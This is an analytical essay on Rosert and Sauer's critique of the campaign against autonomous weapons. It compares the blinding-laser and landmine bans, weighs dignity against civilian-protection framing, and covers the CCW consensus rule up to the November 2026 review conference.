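# Rosert and Sauer on why landmine-style campaigning fits autonomous weapons badly

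## The article and the two earlier bans it compares

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention. These two steps are its "critical functions", and a remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its operator still performs both. Some existing systems meet the definition, such as the Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area until it finds a target and needs no human for either step. The UN term is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and states have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with a general framework and separate protocols on particular weapons. After three informal meetings, the CCW's members referred the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. The CCW traditionally decides by consensus.

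The subject reached the UN largely through the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that began in London in April 2013 and is now called Stop Killer Robots. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. The Campaign belongs to a tradition called humanitarian disarmament, in which coalitions of campaign groups and willing states try to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people. Such coalitions usually appeal to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, and especially to two of its rules. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and a weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it in that way. The rule against unnecessary suffering protects combatants by forbidding weapons that injure them more than military purposes require. It goes back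 at least to 1868, when states meeting in St Petersburg renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams.

The Campaign took its strategy from earlier campaigns in this tradition. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) argue that this strategy suits weapon autonomy badly. Elvira Rosert is a political scientist at Universität Hamburg, and Frank Sauer is a political scientist at Bundeswehr University Munich. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that co-founded the Campaign, and he had already argued for a ban in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016).

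Rosert and Sauer find three mismatches. First, the Campaign's main message was that machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, which better technology might one day make untrue. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first. Second, the Campaign wanted to ban a category of weapons, although autonomy is a function that almost any weapon can acquire. They would instead have states accept a positive obligation (a duty to do something) to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase whose exact content states still dispute. Third, the Campaign was considering moving the talks out of the CCW, which political scientists call venue shift. Rosert and Sauer prefer venue reform, which means staying in the CCW and contesting its consensus rule.

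### The framework

Rosert and Sauer compare the cases using research on how international norms arise. They sort the advice in that literature into components that concern the issue, the actors and the institution, and then look for each component in each case.

On the issue side, campaigners need framing and grafting. Framing means describing an issue so that certain features stand out and move an audience. A good frame is simple, concrete and emotional. For example, opponents of incendiary weapons talked about burning Vietnamese children. Grafting ties a new demand to a norm people already accept, as when campaigners called cluster munitions "de facto landmines".

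The actor-related work begins with "gatekeepers", the established organisations whose attention largely decides which causes others take up. In disarmament these are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Negotiations on small arms followed after both took an interest in the issue, but there were none on depleted uranium, which both neglected. Campaigners also press governments in public and lobby them in private. Rosert and Sauer distinguish the two because public pressure threatens a government's reputation, while lobbying supplies expertise in the hope of changing what officials believe. Coalitions let NGOs and smaller states divide the work.

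Finally, campaigners can choose a forum, change its rules or leave it for another. Their choice depends on who may attend and speak, how open the proceedings are and how the forum makes decisions.

Rosert and Sauer apply this scheme to blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines for two reasons. Diplomats and activists constantly cite both cases when they discuss autonomous weapons, and both efforts ended in a ban, one inside the CCW and the other outside it. The article uses cluster munitions throughout to illustrate grafting or a successful move to another forum, but it doesn't include a case study of them.

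### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Diplomats at the time classed lasers as "future weapons" and considered them less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible damage. Sweden tried again with Switzerland at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in much of the process, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments still thought such weapons were science fiction.

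The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and April 1991. At the first, the experts discussed whether anyone was likely to build these weapons and whether they would blind people. The second covered technical and medical questions. At the third, the experts compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because states opposed to regulation kept saying that it is better to be blinded than killed. At the fourth, they disagreed about whether blinding soldiers already broke the rule against unnecessary suffering, but the great majority wanted a new CCW protocol.

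These meetings supplied the campaign's arguments. Blinding was cruel because the injury is permanent and no surgery or prosthesis helps. Anyone could imagine the fear of losing their sight, which by one estimate that Rosert and Sauer quote provides 80 to 90 per cent of sensory stimulation. Societies would also bear the cost of caring for blinded veterans. In September 1994 the ICRC made this case in an eight-page brochure. Laser weapons were unfamiliar, but the cover showed a familiar injury with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

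The United States remained the obstacle. Its military lawyers considered intentional blinding lawful, as Human Rights Watch reported in September 1995, and at a preparatory meeting that January its delegation had been the only one to oppose any protocol. Then, within a few months, the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet promising to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers; Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes; and fifty-one members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense. Peters (1996) reports in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that on 31 August 1995 the military awarded a $16.8 million contract for its most advanced portable laser weapon, that on 1 September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind permanently, and that on 5 October it cancelled the programme.

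Eight days later the CCW's first review conference, in Vienna, adopted Protocol IV, which bans states from using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The ICRC had wanted a broader ban on blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, but several governments, including the United States, insisted on prohibiting only a type of weapon. The protocol does not cover blindness caused as a side effect of range-finders and other military lasers. A proposal to ban production also failed, partly because it would have needed verification.

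### Landmines

Nobody could dismiss landmines as science fiction, because armies had used them for more than a century. Armies considered them indispensable and defensive, and they were legal, so campaigners had to stigmatize an ordinary weapon.

Campaigners against landmines made their case with data and photographs. The ICRC, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published field hospital data showing how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries, and photographs of amputees showed individual victims. Other reports described the costs of clearing mines, of farmland that people were afraid to plough and of lifelong care for survivors. Studies of past wars suggested that mines had little effect on the outcomes. Campaigners also likened mines to weapons of mass destruction, which kill indiscriminately and escape their users' control. Rosert and Sauer mention in passing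 that the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary", so its successful framing was not entirely accurate.

Six NGOs, including Human Rights Watch but not the ICRC, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, and more than a thousand eventually joined. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) point out in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* that the ICRC's leaders at first preferred mines that would destroy themselves after a conflict, and endorsed a ban only in February 1994, once the campaign was well under way. This case fits the idea of a gatekeeper poorly, because the best-known authority on the subject followed the movement.

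The campaign named governments that resisted a ban and praised those that supported one. Even so, the Vienna conference that dealt with lasers broke down over mines, and its later sessions produced only an amended protocol that treated "smart" mines more leniently than "dumb" ones. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then launched separate negotiations in 1996, known as the Ottawa process. Only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, and decisions needed only a two-thirds majority. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States attended and tried to weaken the text. In December 1997, after 14 months, governments signed a treaty banning the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

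The table sets the two histories beside the autonomous weapons case as Rosert and Sauer saw it in 2020.

| Component | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots": striking, but futuristic |
| Grafting | Unnecessary suffering | Distinction | Distinction, on uncertain ground |
| Gatekeepers | ICRC, later Human Rights Watch | Human Rights Watch, later ICRC | Human Rights Watch; ICRC moving closer |
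| Public pressure | Limited | Heavy | Growing, mostly online |
| Lobbying | Expert meetings | Field data and direct consultation | Briefings and reports for diplomats |
| Leading states | Sweden, France | Canada | None yet |
| Forum | CCW | CCW, then Ottawa process | CCW, with talk of leaving |

Most of the actor-related work looks similar across the columns, and Rosert and Sauer object to little of it. They mainly criticize what appears in the first two rows and the last.

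Rosert and Sauer's table contrasts the firm legal basis for the earlier bans with the shaky basis for a ban on autonomous weapons, but this contrast deserves more doubt than they give it. Blinding lasers were banned even though the legal principle was disputed. The ICRC's own experts could not agree that blinding was already illegal, and Doswald-Beck remembers many officials who resisted any limit on the harm done to soldiers in battle.

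### Why the Campaign inherited the older strategy

Steven Goose of Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote openly that the Campaign "is modeled on" the efforts against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers (Goose, in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*). In a memo on the laser protocol, the Campaign (2014) presented the protocol as proof that states can act before a weapon has caused suffering. Human Rights Watch's longer 2015 memorandum, *Precedent for Preemption*, acknowledges that lasers were one type of weapon, while autonomous weapons form a broad class that could transform warfare. It concludes that these differences make a ban more pressing. That may be so, but the urgency of a ban has no bearing on whether a strategy built for lasers will achieve it.

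Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen offer an explanation for the habit. They studied six disarmament campaigns that began from 1992 onwards, using interviews, campaigners' career histories and links between the organisations' websites. The same organisations and people kept reappearing, though the people changed employers. Mary Wareham, for example, helped to coordinate the landmine campaign in the 1990s, worked on cluster munitions and small arms at Oxfam, and then launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from Human Rights Watch with the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Seven of the eight groups on its first steering committee had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who had been.

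These campaigners knew humanitarian law and how to campaign for a prohibition. Wareham told the researchers, "What we do is humanitarian disarmament", as opposed to arms control. Regulating degrees of autonomy would have required knowledge of programming and military procedure, which Sharkey's committee of academics had. That committee had been asking for regulation.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen go further and attribute the choice to career interests and to rivalry over who would control the issue. Their evidence for this is thinner. The campaigns clearly shared personnel, but they would also have done so if those people simply believed in a method that had worked on mines and cluster munitions. Their account of timing also fits this case poorly. They expect a new campaign to begin when an old one releases its staff, but in 2013 the campaigns against nuclear weapons and against explosive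 weapons in towns were both still running, and money was short. They therefore explain the timing by competition, arguing that Human Rights Watch hurried to follow the small NGO Article 36, which called for a ban in March 2012. But Human Rights Watch had been circulating an internal memo on the subject since October 2011, so rivalry may have sped up its work without having prompted it.

Veterans of the mine and cluster munition campaigns joined the campaign against nuclear weapons from about 2010 and brought their humanitarian frame with them, although nuclear weapons produce no daily count of victims. Despite this imperfect fit, the campaigners used the frame to get a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons adopted in 2017, which should give critics of recycled strategies some pause. However, no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and the campaigners could draw on survivors of Hiroshima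 and Nagasaki, for whom autonomous weapons have no equivalent. Rosert and Sauer cite the nuclear campaign as a good example of mobilisation but do not ask what its borrowed frame means for their thesis.

### How much two successes can prove

Both comparison cases ended in treaties. Successes alone cannot show whether failed campaigns had the same features, and Rosert and Sauer examine no failure in detail, although depleted uranium was an obvious candidate. Autonomous weapons are therefore the only contrast, and the outcome of that campaign was still undecided in 2020. Six years of talks without a treaty is weak evidence of failure, since the laser ban took 22 years from Sweden's first proposal.

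Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their comparison cannot rank the components or identify which combinations are sufficient. They still say it "confirms the necessity" of the components they studied, but even that seems too strong. A component is necessary only if no campaign succeeds without it. By their own account, the ICRC used its expertise to influence governments "instead of mobilizing the public", and the setting in Vienna was "not particularly favorable". Yet states adopted the ban with these two components weak or missing.

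The laser campaign was arguably more public than Rosert and Sauer allow. In May 1995 the ICRC declared that blinding as a method of warfare violated existing law. Carnahan, in *Unnecessary Suffering, The Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, calls this the first time in the ICRC's history that it had publicly denounced a specific method of warfare in such terms. National Red Cross societies prompted debate, the World Medical Association and the World Blind Union joined the appeal, and the American reversal came after a critical report and letters from Congress. This was far from a mass movement, but it was real pressure, so the public-pressure component still holds in a weaker form. The forum component has no similar defence, because the conference was likely to require consensus, and a handful of states settled the most disputed wording among themselves and presented it to the others as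 the only version possible.

The two cases were also connected. Governments convened the Vienna conference because of the outcry over landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure kept anything else on the agenda. The European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity endorsed a laser protocol in resolutions on mines. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded nearly 70 NGOs following the proceedings and media campaigns directed at mines, yet the laser protocol was the only one of the conference's two main tasks to be completed. The laser ban may have needed little mobilisation of its own because it benefited from the mobilisation against landmines. It is therefore a doubtful guide to what a quiet campaign can achieve alone, and the article cannot treat the two bans as fully independent successes. Its three proposals therefore depend on the specific arguments for each.

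Campaign strategy may not have decided these outcomes at all. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combined two historical studies into a list of twelve conditions that favour a successful ban. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, if armed forces have not yet adopted it, if the ban is narrow and if others can detect violations. Autonomous weapons met only one of the twelve conditions, an active civil society, while blinding lasers met most. States gave up little by banning blinding lasers, because they could still use lasers for aiming and to dazzle an enemy temporarily. The American record fits this reading, since by 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one.

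Armies valued landmines, and the campaign to ban them won partly by attacking the belief that they were useful, which suggests that campaigners can contest a weapon's military value. But they did not persuade China, India, Russia or the United States, none of which joined the treaty. Rosert and Sauer treat military value only as one more issue for a campaign to frame. This makes it hard to judge how far any change of strategy would move the states that most want autonomous weapons.

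## The campaign's message: protecting civilians or human dignity

The Campaign's best-known message is its name. "Killer robots" suggests a threat to human survival, and news items routinely carry a picture of the Terminator. In August 2026 the Associated Press still described autonomous weapons as "often known as killer robots" in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Rosert and Sauer object in their 2020 article that the phrase also makes the subject sound like science fiction. Governments that oppose a treaty can then reply that the weapons do not exist yet and that talks are premature, much as diplomats once did with lasers.

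The Campaign also lacked the material that had made earlier messages concrete. In 2020 it had no photographs of victims or casualty figures, and it could not expect autonomous weapons to cause a characteristic injury like blindness or a lost limb. Almost any weapon can operate autonomously, so the victims have the same wounds as anyone else hit by a bullet or a bomb. An autonomous drone may also look exactly like a piloted one. Campaigners need to show that no human chose the target, and even a photograph of the dead would not show this.

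### Do the weapons exist yet?

The general claim that "they do not exist yet" was already wrong in 2020, because the Harpy existed. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, treats the use of such weapons as ordinary military practice. Armed forces use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC's examples include close-in defence systems and some loitering munitions, and also landmines, which it regards as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

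There is much less evidence that autonomous weapons have been used against people. At a UN press briefing in August 2026, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, said there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target people, though he thought events were moving toward such use. He added that defensive weapons on ships had already caused casualties among combatants.

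The journalists had asked about a strike on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. The Insider, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and that its software chose a target during the last stretch of the flight. Its developers had apparently trained it to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a nearby building. According to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. In the version of the article printed by The San Juan Daily Star, the Ukrainian drone expert Vadym Kushnikov described the weapon more modestly, as "a preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects.

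Whether this drone was an autonomous weapon depends on who selected the target. The ICRC's definition excludes a weapon that only locks on to a target its user has already selected. If the operators chose only the station and the software chose the tank, the drone probably meets the definition, though within a very small area. The account comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage, and neither Gisel nor the UN official beside him could comment on it. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account from 2025 of an earlier case, in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike with one another. That case is less clear because the software may have timed an attack on a known position without choosing whom to attack.

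A narrower objection therefore remains, that nobody has confirmed the use of a weapon that selects people as targets. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) still referred to such weapons with the words "if developed". But this is a poor reason to wait, because the ICRC counts preventive bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, among the most effective. The objection harms the Campaign's publicity more than its case for a treaty. There have been victims in Zaporizhzhia, but connecting them with autonomy required an examination of the wreckage.

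### The argument from distinction

The Campaign's main legal argument is that humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate weapons and that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. If both premises are true, autonomous weapons are unlawful no matter how carefully an army uses them.

Few people dispute the first premise. The case for the second is that "civilian" is loosely defined and depends heavily on context. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a hunter or a policeman. Telling which requires understanding the social setting and making value judgements, and programmers cannot write these abilities into software, whether it follows fixed rules or learns from data.

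In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an earlier article that sets out their alternative at length, Rosert and Sauer agree with this description of present machines. But they worry that the premise has a possible "expiration date" because it is a factual claim about technology. They think the progress needed to make it false is unlikely but not impossible. If a machine learned to recognise civilians more reliably than soldiers do, the rule against indiscriminate weapons would no longer apply to it, and the concern for civilians behind the rule would count in its favour. Opponents of a ban already make this point, which draws campaigners into disputes about software that does not yet exist.

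The argument about protecting civilians also proves less than the Campaign wanted. It does not apply to the Harpy, which looks for radar signals, or to a weapon that an army confines to a stretch of open sea. Rosert and Sauer fear that it would lead states to restrict where they use autonomous weapons instead of banning them. They also reject its implication that a machine may kill soldiers freely as long as it spares everyone else.

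The Zaporizhzhia strike, which killed three civilians, also fits the argument badly. On the reported facts, people sent the drone to a civilian petrol station, and it then ran into trouble on the way to a propane tank. The deaths were not caused by software mistaking civilians for soldiers, so better recognition of civilians would not have saved anyone.

One legal argument should last longer. The ICRC points out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. A commander must therefore judge whether every possible strike would be lawful before switching the weapon on. This may be feasible for warships, which remain military targets, but people can surrender, fall wounded or stop fighting between activation and attack, and the law then protects them. Sharper sensors alone would not remove this difficulty, because a human has to make the legal judgement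 and has to make it too early.

A defender of autonomy could still answer that a commander who knows that a weapon reliably recognises surrender has made the judgement the law requires. The ICRC concedes that a human always decides to launch, but its version of the argument does not depend on machines staying bad at recognition. Rosert and Sauer are right about the simple argument in the Campaign's publicity, but they underestimate how far lawyers can rework it.

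### Putting dignity first

Rosert and Sauer would lead with a moral argument instead. Human dignity forbids treating a person as a mere object. A machine that selects a human target compares sensor readings with a stored profile, without understanding what it means to take a life. Leaving the decision to the machine reduces the victim to a data point. The killing is therefore wrong whether the victim is a civilian or a soldier. Better technology cannot refute this argument, because no step in it depends on how well the machine works.

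Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had already raised the dignity argument in 2013, and Human Rights Watch had used it in reports. Rosert and Sauer complain that it was repeatedly overlooked. In August 2018, the Group of Governmental Experts listed ten possible guiding principles. Five were legal, and none mentioned dignity.

Rosert and Sauer also expect the dignity argument to work better on the public, because most people's reaction to these weapons is visceral and has little to do with law. They cite polls in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed such weapons in 2013 and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI in 2018. These polls show that the weapons are unpopular, but not that a campaign about dignity would increase opposition or that governments would follow.

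### Objections to the dignity argument

Critics have pointed out that dignity has several meanings and no agreed definition. The ethicist Deane-Peter Baker calls the dignity objection to autonomous weapons "awkward" for this reason, and the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey has surveyed the doubts about it, though she grants that an appeal to dignity "evokes a strong visceral response". Rosert and Sauer reply that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are also vague, yet the law of war relies on them. This only partly answers the criticism, because military lawyers have decades of practice applying those terms but none applying dignity to weapons.

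Rosert and Sauer's own standards weaken their case for dignity. In 2020 they called the principle that weapons must be controllable a weak point of reference because it exists only in customary law. Dignity is not a recognised test for weapons even there. They place it first in morality, then in human rights law, and much less in humanitarian law, so by their own account of grafting it has less to attach to. Some campaigners try to fill this gap with the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Rosert and Sauer think this worthwhile but fear that it invites another legal dispute. The laser ban gives their case some support, since states adopted it while lawyers still disagreed about the principle behind it.

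A blunter objection is that the victim is dead either way. Rosert and Sauer answer with the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that without a meaningful human decision "the resulting deaths are meaningless and arbitrary". But artillery crews shell map squares without considering anyone in them as a person. If dignity requires somebody to think about the individual victim, much ordinary warfare violates it too. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon over a limited area for an hour may also meet the requirement if it is enough that somebody chose the place and the time. The argument needs an account of how specific the human decision has to be, which is what states dispute when they discuss meaningful human control.

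Rosert and Sauer's second answer concerns the society that does the killing. They argue that a country may lose touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier carries the burden of having killed. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about consequences, so evidence could count against it. Dignity was attractive as an argument because it didn't depend on such evidence.

The hardest objection comes from people who expect autonomous weapons to be more precise and so to save civilians. If a machine would kill three bystanders where a soldier would kill ten, using the machine would still be wrong under the dignity argument, even though the seven people it would spare also have dignity. Rosert and Sauer claim only that their argument is less vulnerable to this objection, and they do not say how many additional deaths they would accept to uphold the principle.

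Opponents of autonomous weapons have a better reply to the claim that these weapons are more precise. Precision comes from sensors and guidance, and a weapon with a human operator can have both. Removing the operator gives an army speed and freedom from a radio link. In Ukraine it also protects the pilots, whom both armies hunt. According to a New York Times article reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, an AI-guided drone can be more accurate than a munition programmed to hit coordinates, but nobody steers that munition either. The reply fails where jamming cuts the link and the only alternative is a set of coordinates. In those cases autonomy might spare civilians, and a defender of dignity would have to accept that forgoing it could mean more civilian deaths.

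The two articles are also in tension. In 2019 Rosert and Sauer admitted that dignity is not a crucial point of reference in the CCW, but argued that other UN bodies respond to it and that the talks would quite likely leave the CCW anyway. A year later they advised campaigners to keep the talks in the CCW. They therefore recommend taking the dignity message to a forum that, by their own account, is not especially receptive to it.

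### What campaigners and the Red Cross say now

Since 2020 the public case against these weapons has put more emphasis on human dignity, while still including the protection of civilians. Stop Killer Robots now warns of "digital dehumanisation", meaning that machines reduce people to data and then act on it. An ICRC expert made much the same point in August 2026, saying that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls it "morally repugnant" for machines to take a life without human control (Al-Monitor, 2026). In a joint appeal that month, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Spoljaric, warned of a "moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

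The older message about protecting civilians is still in use. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in the summary of *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". There is also no good reason to credit Rosert and Sauer with the change to dignity, since others had made the dignity argument before them.

The ICRC's formal proposals show that the two messages can support the same rule. In its August working paper, the ICRC asks states to ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It argues that such weapons would endanger civilians as well as wounded and surrendering soldiers, that police forces might use them in breach of human rights law, and that they could spread to armed groups and criminals. The ICRC does not include dignity among these reasons,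 and it expressly sets ethical concerns aside in the position paper, but the dignity argument would also support a ban on machines that target people.

The proposed wording also follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine almost word for word. The landmine model suits autonomous weapons that target people rather well, even though it is a bad fit for autonomous weapons as a whole. For weapons that target people, the choice of message matters less than Rosert and Sauer suggest.

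Both messages also leave out most autonomous weapons now in service, because these attack objects. The ICRC would allow their use against objects that are military by nature, and its examples include tanks and warships, which have crews. Anyone who argues from dignity has to explain why a machine may sink a ship with sailors aboard but may not shoot one of the sailors. Rosert and Sauer do not address this.

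Campaigners have different plans. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a campaigning guide from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, draws on interviews with fourteen campaigners, including three from Stop Killer Robots. It recommends that campaigns keep their humanitarian purpose and adapt their methods. It suggests hopeful messages about past successes, plain language, more use of social media, and more work with officials and voters in national capitals, whereas campaigners have recently concentrated on diplomats in Geneva and New York. It also recommends recruiting new allies, such as anti-racism groups, which might care that biased algorithms could make autonomous weapons discriminate.

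The guide's advice on messages does not mention dignity. Its main addition is the argument that a ban serves the national interest, because it keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal and so protects a state's own soldiers and civilians. Rosert and Sauer want a message that fits the particular weapon, whereas the Harvard clinic offers much the same advice for mines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons.

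The clinic had a pressing reason to talk about security. In 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty, citing national security. All five border Russia, which never joined, so the treaty had not removed any mines from the arsenal they feared most. The appeal to security is therefore likely to be weakest with the governments that most need persuading. The withdrawals are also a bad sign for the dignity argument. The case for the landmine ban rested on thousands of documented victims, and these states still left once they felt threatened. A principle that deliberately excludes military consequences gives a frightened government no obvious reason to stay in a treaty.

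## Supporters and forum: staying in the UN weapons convention or leaving it

By 2020 the Campaign was losing patience with the CCW, whose Group of Governmental Experts could only discuss autonomous weapons and report back. Campaigners had begun to talk publicly about making a treaty elsewhere. Canada had already moved negotiations on landmines out of the CCW through the Ottawa process, and Norway later did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Rosert and Sauer advised the Campaign not to follow these examples yet.

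### Why they thought it too early

Rosert and Sauer did not object to how the Campaign recruited allies. Its 160 member organisations lobbied governments in their capitals as well as in Geneva and New York, and delegates, especially from the Global South, regularly acknowledged the Campaign's influence on the talks.

The coalition of governments was much weaker. Thirty CCW members supported a ban, most of them from the Global South, and Austria was the only one from the European Union. The French president and several German governments had spoken against autonomous weapons without joining the group. No government had taken the lead as Canada did on landmines and Norway did on cluster munitions, and both had stayed fairly quiet.

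Rosert and Sauer took their numerical test from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who argued in 1998 that a norm spreads quickly once about a third of all states, including influential ones, accept it. Thirty of the UN's 193 members is about 16 per cent, or about half that share.

Cluster munitions, which Rosert and Sauer use as an example, fit the one-third test badly. At the end of the CCW's third review conference in 2006, only 25 states supported Sweden's declaration, and some feared that too few would accept Norway's invitation to negotiate a ban in Oslo. Enough did, and states adopted the treaty in 2008. Norway therefore left the CCW with fewer declared supporters than the Campaign had in 2020. Rosert and Sauer explain the success by the European middle powers among the 25 and by signs that support was growing. They may well be right, but then who the supporters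 are matters more than how many there are. One third is also the point at which other states begin to follow, and a smaller group may reach it by holding a treaty conference.

### Voting inside the CCW

Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to keep working within the UN weapons convention and press for majority voting there. They described consensus as a tradition that is "not necessarily required under the convention".

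The wording gives them some support. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) from the first review conference reproduces part of Article 8, under which a conference "may agree upon amendments". That passage does not specify a voting majority or require consensus. Rule 34, the rule on decisions in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), only refers back to Article 8. When states adopted the same rule in 2001, the conference president affirmed that they had always "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had never voted, according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001). The president would not have needed to affirm this if the rule had clearly required consensus.

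Opponents of voting can reasonably point out that, under Article 8, states adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. International lawyers also treat long and uniform practice as evidence of what a treaty means. The legal case for a vote is arguable, but a government that lost the vote would certainly contest its legality.

Changing the rules first would not avoid the problem. Under the 2006 draft, the conference can amend or suspend its rules by "a decision of the Conference", and if decisions require consensus, one state can block any change to the consensus rule indefinitely. Rule 20 may offer a way round this, because the president rules immediately on points of order and the ruling stands unless the conference overrules it. A president could rule that a vote is in order, and states that insist on consensus would seem to need consensus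 to overturn the ruling. States were due to confirm a later set of rules for 2026, so the details may differ. The manoeuvre would also need a bold president, and few governments seem to want the job. In 2025 the Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate one, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

When Russia has blocked procedure, other states have generally worked around it without voting. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that at the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules only if the others restricted observers, so the members met informally. Stop Killer Robots describes an earlier meeting that the Brazilian chair made informal after two days of deadlock. The informal format allowed a conversation, but it ended the recording and live streaming.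 Members of the cluster munition treaty can resolve such disputes more easily by voting. Under rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, they decide procedural questions by a simple majority and substantive ones by two-thirds.

Even if a vote succeeded, a CCW protocol would bind only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could vote against it and stay outside. The result would be much like a treaty made elsewhere, except that opponents who had taken part in the negotiations might find it easier to join later. Opponents might also stop attending the negotiations. Reforming the CCW and leaving it would both probably produce a treaty without the main military powers, though Rosert and Sauer treat them as very different strategies.

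### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's sixth review conference, in 2021, ended without an agreement on autonomous weapons after opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. In 2023 the members gave the experts a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair then drafted and revised a text. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

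On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 CCW members had reached consensus on the experts' text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They had made concessions to reach agreement. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards.

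The review conference was meant to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, but a dispute over who could speak came first. On the Thursday and Friday before it opened, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observer organisations to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted the whole segment to stop if any member complained. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, writes that Russia was mainly objecting to the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called Russia's conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States objected too. Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, publishes Løvold's newsletter.

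On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda, but delegates discussed the substance later in the week. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations and wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. About a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. A clear majority backed a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

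In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the wording of that version through the last two days.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law |
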